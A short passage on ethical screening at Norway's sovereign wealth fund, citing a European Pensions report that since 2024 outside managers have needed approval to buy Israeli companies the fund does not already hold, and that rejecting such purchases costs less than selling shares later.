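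The same check works before a purchase. European Pensions' *Norges Bank strengthens coordination with Council on Ethics amid Israeli scrutiny* reports that since 2024 the fund's outside managers have needed approval to invest in Israeli companies it doesn't already own. The fund has rejected some of these purchases, which costs far less than selling the shares later.
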